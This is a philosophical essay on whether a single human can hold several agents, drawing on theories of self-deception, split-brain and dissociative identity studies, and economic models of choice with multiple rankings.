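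According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, Davidson and the philosopher David Pears both responded by dividing the mind, and Pears sometimes seemed willing to treat a part as at least an incipient agent. In *Motivated Irrationality* (1984), Pears described a sub-system that develops around the wish for the comforting belief. It wants the rest of the person, which he called the main system, to adopt that belief, and it stops the main system's caution from intervening because it knows that caution would prevent this. This sub-system has a goal, information and a plan, so if it exists, it is a sub-agent in the full sense.

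Jean-Paul Sartre had already objected to a similar idea in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). In Freud's theory, a censor keeps unacceptable wishes out of consciousness. Sartre argued that the censor must be able to recognise a wish in order to keep it out, and must know that it is doing so. If the censor also has to hide this knowledge from itself, it is deceiving itself, so the theory explains one case of self-deception with another.

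Pears can answer part of this objection. His sub-system knows that the business is failing and deceives the main system, as one person might deceive another, so it does not deceive itself. But we then have to explain why the sub-system cares what the main system believes. If it cares because it wants the man to have peace of mind, it is hard to distinguish from the man himself, who wants the same thing.

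Mark Johnston argued in 1988 that self-deception does not require a second agent. Plants grow towards the light without intending to, a response biologists call a tropism, and Johnston proposed that the mind has tropisms too. When someone is anxious that something may be true and wishes it were not, the anxiety and the wish can cause a comforting belief, which reduces the anxiety. This serves a purpose, but no agent in the mind plans it. The businessman might just find himself reading the good month's figures more often than the bad month's.

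Johnston's account fits many cases of wishful thinking, including Davidson's example of a young man who believes he has a well-shaped calf because he would like to have one. It fits less well when someone avoids the truth in inventive ways. If the businessman cancels the accountant's visit, tells his staff to stop sending him reports, and later finds an excuse not to open a letter from the bank, his behavior appears planned. But the businessman himself may be planning it, perhaps without admitting to himself why. To show that a sub-system is planning, Pears would need evidence that the plan depends on information or goals that only the sub-system has.

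### Commitment to rational unity

Carol Rovane asks what makes any agent a single agent, rather than starting with a part and asking whether it is an agent. She answers that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to rational unity within a set of attitudes. Achieving rational unity means resolving inconsistencies, accepting what one's beliefs imply, ranking one's options without cycles, and acting on a judgement that takes all the attitudes in the set into account.

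An agent must accept these standards and criticise itself when it falls short, but it does not have to meet them. The stamp collector with circular preferences is therefore one agent if she agrees that she ought to make them consistent, even though a test that required consistent preferences would exclude her.

Rovane's criterion does not mention bodies. Biology determines what counts as one human being, but she thinks rational unity takes effort and can cover one whole human life, part of a life, or parts of several lives. If the people who run a company reasoned from the company's aims, worked out what follows from them and corrected the company's inconsistencies, the company would be an agent. Rovane thinks this usually makes its members less unified, because some of each member's thinking now belongs to the company. What remains of a member's thinking may form an agent somewhat smaller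 than a human being.

On this view, we should ask how each side of a conflict treats the other's reasons. Rationality requires an agent to take account of its own attitudes, and of someone else's only if it already has a reason to care about them. If the smoker weighs her craving against her health and thinks she ought to settle the matter, she is one agent. There may be two agents if one set of attitudes plans how to smoke, another plans how to prevent it, and each treats the other only as an obstacle.

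This can be hard to apply. Schelling's hotel guest, who asks for a room without a television, also treats her later desire as an obstacle. But she may have weighed the pleasure of watching a film against sleep in a single deliberation and decided that sleep matters more. To count her late-night attitudes as a second agent, we would need evidence that they have their own standards and deliberations.

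The main objection to Rovane's criterion is that it seems circular. A commitment appears to need an agent to make it, so it cannot be what creates that agent. If the human being makes the effort to become unified, the human being was apparently an agent already. Rovane's defenders could reply that the effort consists of particular thoughts, such as noticing an inconsistency and revising a belief because of it, and that an agent is nothing more than such thoughts related in the right way.

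That reply avoids the circularity but makes the boundary harder to find, because one thought can belong to many sets. The smoker's belief that the shop closes at ten is useful to her whether she wants to buy cigarettes or avoid them. Showing that there are two agents would require more than sorting her desires into two groups. Each group would need to make its own attempts to become consistent and have its own response when it failed.

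Unity also comes in degrees. In *Composite Subjectivity and Psychological Conflict*, Roelofs imagines Jekyll and Hyde sharing one body at the same time. Roelofs uses fiction because real cases of dissociative identity disorder, in which a person seems to have several identities, are more complicated. In one version, the two share all their information. When Jekyll realises that a vulnerable person is in the next room, Hyde immediately acts on it. When someone pricks their finger, they feel a single pain, which makes Hyde want revenge while Jekyll wonders why anyone would do it. They look like one subject if we consider their information and two if we consider their desires. We could also make them gradually more or less unified without finding an obvious point at which two become one.

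Roelofs proposes counting Jekyll, Hyde and the pair as three subjects of consciousness. The pair is unified enough to be one subject, and Jekyll and Hyde are each more unified than the pair, so each is a smaller subject within the larger one. Roelofs thinks everyday inner conflict may differ from this only in degree. Sometimes a group of desires refuses to accept a decision that took them into account, as a political party might refuse to abide by a vote in parliament.

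Applied to agents, this proposal would let us recognise a sub-agent without denying that the whole person is an agent, just as we can recognise both a company and its sales manager. But it needs a minimum standard, since otherwise any few desires that fit together unusually well would count as a sub-agent. Roelofs also warns that such groups may not correspond to separate mechanisms in the brain. Two personalities could depend on the same brain tissue, or one personality on two separate mechanisms.

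## Divided access to information: split-brain patients and dissociative identity disorder

The smoker's craving and her resolution both draw on everything she knows, which is a good reason to count her as one agent. Some people's knowledge seems to be divided. After split-brain surgery, a patient may pick out a key with her left hand and then say she is holding a ring. Some patients with dissociative identity disorder say they remember nothing of what they did yesterday under another name.

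These cases suggest an *access test*, by which two centres are distinct to the degree that information in one cannot guide the reasoning, speech and action of the other. These three uses come from the philosopher Ned Block, who calls a state *access-conscious* if its content is available for all of them. Lövgren (2025), in *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*, extends the idea to pairs of states, which have *access unity* if the person can use their contents together. A woman who hears flies in her kitchen and smells something foul can infer that food has gone off. If she only hears the flies and her husband only notices the smell, neither has both clues until one of them speaks. So an investigator should give each suspected centre a different item, then look for something the person could do only by using both.

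The test can help count the streams of consciousness, agents and persons in one human being, and the three counts may differ. A stream of consciousness is a set of experiences that someone has together, such as seeing this page while hearing rain. A person, as the word is used here, can make promises and answer for what she does. The test is most useful for counting agents, because an agent acts on its own information. But an agent also needs goals, so a centre with private information and no goals would only be storing that information.

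### The key and the ring

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of nerve fibres joining the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading, and researchers call people who have had this operation split-brain patients. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues began testing these patients in the 1960s.

Their procedure relies on how the brain is wired. What a person sees to the left of the point she is looking at goes to her right hemisphere, and what she sees to the right goes to her left. Each hemisphere mostly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left can speak. The patient looks at a central point while the experimenter flashes a word or picture to one side for about a tenth of a second, which gives her no time to move her eyes. A screen hides her hands.

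Lövgren describes one of Sperry's experiments, in which the word "key" appeared on a patient's left and "ring" on her right. She said she had seen "ring" and denied seeing another word. When the experimenter asked her to find the object with her left hand, she chose a key, although a ring and a keyring were also there. She then said she had picked out a ring.

Each word was available for some purpose. "Ring" guided her speech, while "key" guided a search in which she had to understand the word and recognise the object by touch. Lövgren contrasts this with blindsight, a condition in which people deny seeing an object but can guess facts about it. One thirsty patient could say where an object was but did not reach for it, although it was a glass of water. The split-brain patient's search was much more like ordinary action. But nothing she did used both words, so the two states lacked access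 unity.

*Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe, whose left hand drew a cowboy hat after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, though he could not explain why. In another experiment, the researchers flashed a digit on his left. He guessed numbers aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to signal a higher or lower one, until he said the right number. It looks as if one agent was giving hints to another. But De Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the digit and found it hard to say, in which case the game helped him find the word. A researcher could check this by asking him to pick out the digit with his right hand. If his only difficulty was with speech, he should succeed.

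Sperry concluded that split-brain patients have "two separate conscious entities or minds, running in parallel in the same cranium" (quoted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998).

### Patients who can answer with either hand

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged Sperry's conclusion in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). As in the earlier studies, their two patients could not compare items on opposite sides of the visual field. But wherever an item appeared, they knew it was there, and they did much better than chance at saying where it was, how it was tilted and what it was. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even when they were highly confident. Pinto's group concluded that the operation splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

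These results show that the access test is ambiguous. An item on the left could guide speech and both hands, so it was not confined to one centre. Yet the patients could not compare it with an item on the right to judge whether the two matched. The test therefore finds one centre when we apply it to speech and action, but two when we apply it to this simple comparison.

The answer also varies with the kind of information. De Haan and colleagues report that nearly all the patients tested can tell whether two line segments on opposite sides of the midline would meet if extended, and whether two dots flashed in succession on opposite sides look like a single moving dot. Most cannot compare shapes or objects across the midline.

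There are three main explanations for how an answer gets from the hemisphere that saw the item to a hand or mouth that the other hemisphere mostly controls. Fibres deeper in the brain, which surgeons leave intact, may carry the information. A hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. Or one hemisphere may cue the other through slight movements of the eyes or face, which patients have had years to learn.

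These explanations have different implications for how many agents there are. If deep fibres carry the identity of a picture, both hemispheres have access to it. If the right hemisphere moves the right arm itself, no information has crossed between the hemispheres, although this would not explain a correct answer in words. If one hemisphere cues the other, information does cross, but this is compatible with there being two agents, just as two card players can signal to each other across a table.

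A woman who writes herself a shopping list passes information through the outside world, and that does not make her two agents, so counting only information that travels inside the skull seems too narrow. It may be better to ask how much information a route can carry. A twitch could indicate left or right, or pick out one of a few familiar pictures, but it could hardly convey a new and detailed scene. An investigator could therefore make cueing much harder by using a large set of unfamiliar pictures.

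De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides of this dispute, agree that the evidence does not yet show whether consciousness is divided in these patients. There could be two agents who synchronise what they do, or one agent with a poorly integrated stream of information, like someone watching a film whose sound is out of step with the picture. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, have since argued again that conscious processes remain unified.

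### A centimetre of fibres

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested four new patients. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three, NR, TJ and LJ. In the fourth, BT, they had left about a centimetre in the splenium, the region at the back.

Most tasks had one version that a single hemisphere could manage and another that required information to cross. In the touch task, for example, the experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who then indicated the place either on the same hand or on the other one. The scores show the number of correct answers out of the number of trials:

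| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicate a touch on the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Indicate a touch on the opposite hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Count fingers shown on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | no result |
| Count fingers shown on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | no result |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

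Bekir and colleagues had expected BT to pass only the visual tasks, because on the standard account the splenium mainly serves vision, but he passed every task. The other three patients showed the classic pattern. TJ insisted she felt nothing in her left hand, although she could use that hand to locate touches on it accurately. Her right hand could not arrange four coloured blocks into a square, and she said something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then copied most of the patterns quickly.

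Bekir and colleagues take these results as evidence against Pinto's claim that control of action stays unified, and suggest that cueing could explain his findings. The touch results are strong, especially TJ's 4 out of 30, but some of the others are weak. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand, which the researchers count as chance performance because the result narrowly missed statistical significance. They also assume he had a one in five chance of guessing each object, which is far too high unless he knew which five objects to expect.

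The two groups of patients may also differ. The three with a complete cut were tested between six months and about three years after surgery, so they had less time to learn cues than many earlier patients. NR, unlike TJ, copied every block pattern with both hands, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks at home. A test that is conclusive for TJ may therefore not be conclusive for every split-brain patient.

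BT had lost most of his corpus callosum but showed no loss of access on these tasks, so access doesn't simply depend on how much of the corpus callosum remains. Bekir and colleagues suggest that there may be a threshold below which the remaining fibres cannot support reorganisation, and that BT's brain had time to adapt in the six years since his surgery. Brain scans are consistent with his results. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found widespread coordinated activity between the hemispheres in patients with a partial cut, even where only a centimetre of the splenium remained (*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, 2025). Patients with a complete cut had lost most of this coordination.

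Coordinated activity between the hemispheres does not show that they have access to the same information, though. A conference abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society describes a further study, which tested whether shared input could make two disconnected hemispheres look connected. Eight patients, six with a complete cut and two with a partial one, lay in a scanner at rest and then watched a film for 15 minutes. Two strangers watching the same film in different cities would probably show some matching brain activity, although neither has access to what the other knows.

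### When the hands disagree

Some split-brain patients' hands have worked against each other, mostly soon after surgery. Gazzaniga described a man who sometimes pulled his trousers up with one hand while the other pulled them down. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, quotes the neurologist Andrew Akelaitis, who in 1945 noted "an apparent conflict between the desired act and the actually performed act".

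The trousers case seems to meet Plato's conditions better than the case of the thirsty man. An observer can see both hands pulling the same trousers in opposite directions at once, so this is not a rapid change of mind. But as with Socrates' archer, the principle of opposites proves only that the opposing movements belong to different hands.

To divide his mind, we would need opposed states in it. Akelaitis's phrase mentions only one desire and an act that goes against it, and a motor mechanism with no goal of its own might produce such an act. The access test would help us decide whether there is a second agent. Suppose the hand pulling the trousers down is following an instruction that only the right hemisphere saw, and undoes a belt that gets in the way. Its movements would then show a goal and information that the speaking side lacks. This private information and flexible pursuit of a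 goal would be good evidence of a second agent, and just as good if the other hand were idle.

### Experiences that nobody can combine

If the woman in the keyring experiment is a single subject, she may have seen "key" and "ring" together, according to Tim Bayne and David Chalmers. They argue that her access to the two words could break down while her experience of them remained unified. She would then have one stream of consciousness but be unable to use all of it at once.

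Lövgren disagrees, arguing that when someone can report and act on what she perceives, the best explanation is usually that she consciously experiences it. So when she can't use two contents together, our default assumption should be that she doesn't experience them together. This conclusion depends on the patient being a single subject, because if each hemisphere is a separate subject, the two experiences are no more disunified than yours and mine.

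The default seems sensible, but it is not strong evidence. In Block's example, someone deep in conversation suddenly notices a drill and realises it has been going for some time. She may have been hearing it all along without being able to report it. Lövgren attributes this to a lack of attention, but if experience without access can occur for one reason, it might also occur for others.

The access test can't settle some more extreme cases. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect a diseased hemisphere from the other hemisphere and from almost all input and output. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* reports that a pattern of activity across several brain areas persists there. The isolated hemisphere can't speak or move anything, so the test would find only one centre in the patient. That is probably the right count of agents, since something that can't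 act isn't an agent, but it doesn't tell us whether the isolated hemisphere has a stream of consciousness.

### No whole number, or two thinkers and one person

In *Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness* (1971), the philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed the early experiments and considered several ways of counting the patients' minds, but found none of them satisfactory. The right hemisphere does things that are too intelligent for an automaton, so it is hard to say that only the left has a mind. If one mind contained everything from both hemispheres, it would have to both know and not know the answer to the same question. But two minds seem too many for someone who cooks, talks and goes for walks like anybody else. Saying that a second mind appears only in the laboratory doesn't help either, because the experiments do not change the brain's anatomy.

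Nagel concluded that a split-brain patient has no whole number of minds. In a passage that Lövgren quotes, he wrote that the idea of "a single person, a single subject of experience and action" is in difficulty. The access test makes this less mysterious. If access comes in degrees and differs between tasks, some systems will fall between one centre and two. The number of minds may then be indeterminate, much as the number of hills on a stretch of rough ground can be.

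Schechter is more willing to give numbers. She argues that a split-brain patient has two subjective perspectives and two intentional agents, one of each per hemisphere, but is one person. She considers the agents distinct thinkers because they mostly influence each other indirectly. But both identify with the same human being, and neither can distinguish itself from the other. In her view, being a person depends on a kind of self-consciousness that matters in dealings with other people, and in those dealings the two thinkers function as one.

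This explains why patients seem so ordinary outside the laboratory. De Haan and colleagues think it unlikely that a mute, conscious right hemisphere would never have made itself known. But on Schechter's account, the right hemisphere takes itself to be the patient, whom everyone already knows about, so it has no reason to announce itself.

Schechter counts a split-brain patient as one person because, she argues, the patient's two thinkers lack the capacity to tell themselves apart. One might object that two people do not become one by failing to notice each other. Twins who had never met, and who each believed that only one person lived in their shared house, would still be two. But the twins could learn that they are two and then speak and make promises separately, which Schechter thinks the two thinkers cannot do. This is a reasonable ground for counting one person, but it makes the count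 depend on what the thinkers could learn. If a right hemisphere came to understand its situation and sign its own name to letters, Schechter would have a reason to revise her answer.

### Memories that cross between identities

People with dissociative identity disorder have gaps in memory that ordinary forgetting doesn't explain. One of a patient's identities, often called *alters*, may say she has no memory of what another did. If that is true, the access test should show a barrier between the two identities.

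Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested for amnesia between identities in *Interidentity amnesia for neutral, episodic information in dissociative identity disorder* (2003). They asked 31 patients to learn some words in one identity, then switch to another and learn a second set. If the second identity had no access to the first words, those words could not interfere with memory for the second set. The researchers also tested whether the patients recognised words from the earlier session. Twenty-one patients said they remembered nothing from it, yet the patients' recall and recognition scores did not differ from those of people without the disorder.

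A barrier between identities might block only personal memories, and not words on a list. So in *Inter-identity autobiographical amnesia in patients with dissociative identity disorder* (2012), Huntjens, Bruno Verschuere and Richard McNally used details from patients' own lives. Eleven patients responded to words on a screen while in an identity that claimed not to know the details. People are usually slower to reject a word that means something to them, and the patients' reaction times indicated that they recognised details belonging to the other identity.

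The second result is weaker evidence than the recognition scores in the earlier study. The delay shows that information affected the patient's response, but not that she could have used it in conversation or planning. The blindsight patient's brain also had information about the glass of water. The patients in the earlier study, by contrast, used the information to give correct answers.

Neither result means the patients were lying. Someone who is convinced she can't remember yesterday may not try, and may be surprised when she picks the right word. Huntjens and her colleagues recommend that the diagnostic criterion stress that the amnesia is subjective.

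Other studies have found more separation. In *Memory, Amnesia, and Dissociative Identity Disorder* (1997), Eric Eich and colleagues tested nine patients, who could recall almost nothing they had studied in another identity. Some indirect tests did show transfer between identities. Seeing a picture in one identity helped patients identify a fragment of it in another, although a similar test with words showed no such effect. But patients can easily withhold what they remember, deliberately or not, so a failure to recall is poor evidence of a barrier.

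In 2003, Simone Reinders and colleagues scanned the brains of 11 patients with dissociative identity disorder while the patients listened to accounts of a traumatic memory. Each patient listened in an identity that regarded the memory as her own and in one that didn't, and brain activity differed between the two. In a later study, people without the disorder who were told to imitate the two states did not reproduce these patterns. This suggests that patients are not simply acting. It does not show that one identity lacks information available to the other, because a person may respond very differently to the same story when frightened than when calm.

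### What alters have in common

In *First Person Plural* (1991), the philosopher Stephen Braude treats alters as distinct centres of self-awareness, since each regards different memories and feelings as its own. But alters usually share a language and most everyday skills, and they often seem to arise to cope with something the person could not face. Braude argues that this makes most sense if one subject underlies them all.

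The shared skills don't prove there is only one agent, because two agents could use the same brain mechanisms for grammar or for tying shoelaces. The apparent purpose of alters is better evidence, though Johnston's account of self-deception suggests that a mental process can serve a purpose without any agent having planned it.

Braude also warns against assuming that the divisions were always there. An axe can split a table in two even though the carpenter didn't make it by joining those two pieces. So even if some patients contain several agents, it doesn't follow that they always did, or that everyone does. De Haan and colleagues mention an argument that two consciousnesses after split-brain surgery are less credible because they would imply two before it. Braude's point is also a good reply to that argument.

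### Whether two people can share a body

In *Was Jekyll Hyde?*, Olson (2003) argues that no amount of divided access could put two people in one body. He imagines a human being with one personality, Even, on even days and another, Odd, on odd days. Even is cheerful and enjoys smoking, while Odd is sullen and detests it. Neither can remember what the other has done, and Even can find out only by questioning witnesses or looking at the mess in the bedroom.

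The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker would count two people here. He argues that mental states belong to systems, and that the states within a system combine to produce action. If Even wants chocolate, and only Odd believes that there is chocolate in the bottom drawer, the desire and the belief will not combine to make anyone go to the drawer. So there are two systems, and Shoemaker holds that one subject cannot have two. His argument is close to using the access test to count people. Olson asks why a single being could not have two systems, and finds no answer in Shoemaker's theory.

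His own argument has three premises:

1. If Even and Odd are two people, they differ mentally. For example, one may be conscious while the other is not.
2. Two material people who differ mentally in this way must also differ in some non-mental respect that accounts for it.
3. Even and Odd have the same body, made of the same matter in the same surroundings, so if they are material they do not differ in any such respect.

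It follows that Even and Odd are one person, unless people are not material things at all.

The third premise is the easiest to attack, especially for a split-brain patient, whose two suspected thinkers have a hemisphere each. Olson considers a similar reply, that Even and Odd might be different parts of one brain. He objects that Even and Odd are supposed to be people like us, so we would all have to be brains or parts of brains, weighing about three pounds at most. If Even is instead the whole animal minus the part that does Odd's thinking, we need to explain why that part of the brain is not part of him. Saying that they exist on alternate days doesn't help either, because someone with temporary amnesia would then cease to exist until her memory came back.

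These objections are serious against counting two people but weaker against counting two agents. Olson relies on Even and Odd being the same kind of thing as the rest of us, but a sub-agent could be part of the brain of a human being who is also an agent. Olson would probably reply that anything with goals and information is a thinking being, and that only the whole animal thinks. He also asks how anyone could know that she was the animal and not the brain if both were thinking. That question is difficult only if the two would have different thoughts about which of them they were, and on Schechter's view the thinkers in a split-brain patient cannot ask it.

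## What a pattern of choices can show about the number of agents

To use the access test, an investigator has to give each suspected agent different information. Often she can't, and has only a record of what someone chose and what else was on offer. Economists have worked out fairly precisely what we can infer from such a record.

If a person always takes the best available option according to one fixed ranking, then whatever she picks from a menu, she also picks from any smaller menu that still includes it. Someone who picks soup when offered soup, salad and pasta will pick soup again when the pasta runs out. Economists call this condition *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) explain in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* that one ranking can account for all of a person's choices if and only if the choices meet this condition.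 When they don't, it is natural to suspect that there is more than one ranking, and perhaps more than one agent.

### Three voters and one student

Someone who picks x over y, y over z and z over x is choosing in a circle, like the stamp collector. Whichever one she picks when offered all three, she rejects it in one of the pairs, so her choices break the condition.

The three voters in the voting paradox could rank the options as follows:

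- Ann ranks x first, then y, then z.
- Ben ranks y first, then z, then x.
- Cara ranks z first, then x, then y.

Ann and Cara prefer x to y, Ann and Ben prefer y to z, and Ben and Cara prefer z to x. By majority vote, the group therefore chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each by two to one.

The mathematician Kenneth May found the same circle in individuals. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported an experiment in which 62 college students chose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time:

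| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Ranking the partners by intelligence gives Ann's order, ranking them by looks gives Ben's, and ranking them by money gives Cara's. As a group, the students preferred x to y by 39 to 23, y to z by 57 to 5, and z to x by 33 to 29. Seventeen of them also held all three of these preferences individually. A student would do so if she chose, from each pair, the partner who was better on two of the three counts.

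Without the names, an observer could not tell the majority choices of all 62 students from the choices of one of the 17.

It is also unclear whether the 17 students had stable circular preferences. If each student had answered each question at random, with the group's proportions as the odds, we would expect about 19 students to go round the circle in this direction and about one in the other, close to what May found. Asking people the same questions many times gives better evidence. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners. Overall, four models that assume consistent rankings explained their choices better than four models that allow circles.

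### As many rankings as it takes

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler considered explaining a record of choices by several rankings, with one ranking determining each choice. This is always possible, because with N options we can write N rankings, each with a different option at the top, and attribute each choice to the ranking headed by the option chosen. Even someone who picked dinners from a menu at random would fit this description, with one "self" for each dish.

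N − 1 rankings are always enough. If b is an option the person does not pick from the full menu, we can write one ranking for each of the other options, with that option first and b second. When she picks something other than b, the ranking headed by her choice explains it. When she picks b, at least one option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking headed by a missing option explains her choice because b is the highest-ranked option left.

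With three options, two rankings can explain any pattern of choices. Suppose one of May's students with circular preferences picks x when she can choose among all three partners. The rankings x, y, z and z, y, x explain all her choices if the second applies only when she chooses between x and z. Her choices therefore fit both a vote among three criteria and two selves who take turns.

A theory that fits every possible record makes no predictions, so "she has several selves" is untestable until someone limits the number of selves or says how they combine. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the proportion of possible records that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain shrinks towards zero. It would therefore be striking if two rankings explained someone's choice from every one of the more than a million menus that can be made from twenty dishes.

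But the smallest number of rankings that fits a record of choices can exceed the number of agents who made them. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. She has one ranking of slices by size and one rule for using it. Kalai and colleagues show that explaining her choices as switching between rankings requires log₂N rankings for N slices, rounded up, which is three for eight slices and four for sixteen. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale requires even more, nearly as many rankings as there are candidates when the list is long. They suggest that two opposed considerations, which he balances each time, might explain his choices better.

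The smallest number of rankings that can explain someone's choices can also be too low to show how they decide. A woman might take the most ethical option if it meets her minimum ethical standard, and otherwise take whatever suits her best. She seems to switch between two aims, but one ranking explains all her choices. It puts the options that meet her standard first, from most to least ethical, and the rest below them, in order of how well they suit her.

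### The diner and the frogs' legs

A diner orders chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also has frogs' legs. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave this example in 1957, and Kalai and colleagues use it to illustrate their method.

The diner's choices violate the condition for a single ranking, because she chose steak from the longer menu and chicken from the shorter one, which still offered steak. Two rankings are enough to explain her choices, if one with steak above chicken determines what she orders when the restaurant serves frogs' legs, and one with the reverse order determines it otherwise.

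But a single agent would also choose this way if the menu told her something about the kitchen. Frogs' legs are hard to cook, so a restaurant that offers them probably has a skilled chef. Suppose the diner values the dishes as follows:

| | Good kitchen | Bad kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | 10 | 2 |
| Chicken | 7 | 5 |

If the short menu leaves her thinking there is a 30 percent chance the kitchen is good, steak is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 to her and chicken is worth 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.6, so she orders chicken. If seeing frogs' legs on the menu raises her estimate to 90 percent, steak is worth 9.2 and chicken 6.8, so she orders steak. Her values are the same in both cases, and only her beliefs have changed.

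Sen called this the "epistemic value of the menu". It undermines the inference that she has two rankings, because steak from a doubtful kitchen and steak from a good one are different options. But this finer description of the options needs evidence, as it did with the thirsty man's cup. An investigator might give the diner the short menu and an enthusiastic review of the chef. If she now orders steak, information about the kitchen probably explains the original switch. Similarly, if the guest at the tea party takes the largest slice when nobody is watching, she had been trying not to look greedy.

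Kalai and colleagues accept Sen's point that we cannot judge whether choices are consistent from the choices alone. They recommend counting rankings mainly when an investigator knows nothing about the chooser's motives. That is sensible, but in those cases we are also least able to tell what the rankings stand for.

### Saying how the selves combine

In Kalai and colleagues' account, any ranking can determine any choice. A theory of several selves might be better if it specified how the selves make decisions together.

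In *Reason-based choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz treat a hard choice as bargaining between two selves. As Bhardwaj and LiCalzi describe the rule, each self gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower, and the person picks the option whose lower score is highest. Suppose one self wants the cheapest of three laptops and the other wants the most powerful, which is also the most expensive. The cheapest and most expensive laptops each score 2 from one self and 0 from the other, while the middle one scores 1 from both, so the person buys the middle one. If the shop withdraws the cheapest laptop, the other two tie. The rule explains the *compromise effect*, the well-documented tendency to favour an option more when it is in the middle of the range.

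A definite rule like this usually does not make the number of selves discoverable. Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* that even a complete theory of how preferences combine usually has no testable implications unless the researcher also limits the number of selves. An earlier working paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2012), calculates how many selves a researcher might need to explain a record of choices. It counts the "mistakes" in the record, which measure how far the choices depart from a single ranking. Under one further assumption about the combining rule, and apart from exceptional cases, five *utility functions* (rankings that also give each option a number) are enough for each mistake.

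A researcher can therefore add selves to make her theory fit choices that would otherwise contradict it. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that she needs reliable information about the number of selves from some other source. She may be able to get it for a household by counting the members, but for a single person, the number of selves is what she is trying to learn from the choices.

Choices may also fail to reveal which rule the selves use. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2022) studies choosers who may find several options acceptable, or none. In its model, inner voters each approve some of the options, and the chooser accepts any option approved by more than a certain share of them. The paper proves that every threshold has the same testable implication: an option accepted from a menu is also accepted from any smaller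 menu that contains it. Checking this condition alone therefore cannot distinguish a chooser who needs one inner vote from one who needs a majority, although the two rules may require different minimum numbers of voters to fit the same choices.

Their paper also discusses an example from Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok, in which Mrs. Watson rents a film for her children, Alice and Tom. She chooses the children's favourite film, or tosses a coin between their favourites if they disagree. Her choices reflect two rankings that belong to two agents, Alice and Tom, neither of whom is inside Mrs. Watson.

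### Limiting the number to two

In *Choice via Dual Ownership*, Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026) limit the rankings to two and say that the ranking that determines a choice "owns" it. They leave open whether the owners are people, selves or different considerations.

Their basic test is whether the choices include a reversal, in which someone picks an option from a large menu but rejects it from a smaller menu that still includes it. If both menus had the same owner, with one fixed ranking, the best option on the large menu would also be the best on the small one. A reversal therefore means that the menus have different owners, provided that each owner's ranking is fixed. The diner's order of steak and then chicken is a reversal, but it doesn't show that there are two owners if the explanation about the kitchen is right, because the ranking of dishes is then not fixed.

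Some records would need more than two owners. Suppose a man shopping for a coat rules out any coat if the shop has a similar one for less, then takes the best-looking coat that remains. From three coats he takes his favourite. When the shop adds a cheap imitation of it, he takes his second choice. When the shop adds another cheap coat that resembles both his favourite and his second choice, he takes his third. The three original coats were available each time, so no two of his choices can come from the same ranking, and the record requires three owners. Two owners cannot explain his choices, but it would be a mistake to conclude that he contains a third agent, because he is one man applying two criteria in a fixed order.

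Bhardwaj and LiCalzi also study particular rules for deciding who owns a menu. In one, control can pass from one owner to the other as the menu grows but never back, as when a child makes small decisions and a parent makes large ones. This rule is testable because it allows at most one reversal along any series of growing menus. The diner would break it if she switched from chicken to steak when the restaurant added frogs' legs, and then back to chicken when it added snails.

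Even when two owners fit the choices, an observer may not be able to tell which goals belong to the same owner. In another of Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's rules, each owner has a favourite, and the one whose favourite the other dislikes less takes charge. If they are tied, both favourites count as chosen. Suppose both owners would rather watch any film than do any chore, but one prefers comedies while the other prefers westerns, and one prefers washing up while the other prefers ironing. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's results imply that an observer could not tell whether the owner who prefers comedies also prefers washing up, so she would not know either owner's full ranking.

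*A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2022) describes a case where an observer can do better. Bob paid $100 for a ticket to a basketball game, and on the day there is a snowstorm. The game would give him 180 units of enjoyment, but the drive would give him 200 units of displeasure, so he ought to stay at home. If he does, he will have to admit that buying the ticket was a mistake. If he goes and tells himself that he loves basketball enough to value the game at 300, he can see the purchase as reasonable. In this model, he goes if self-justification has more than one-sixth of the weight in his decision. He would have stayed at home if the ticket had been free.

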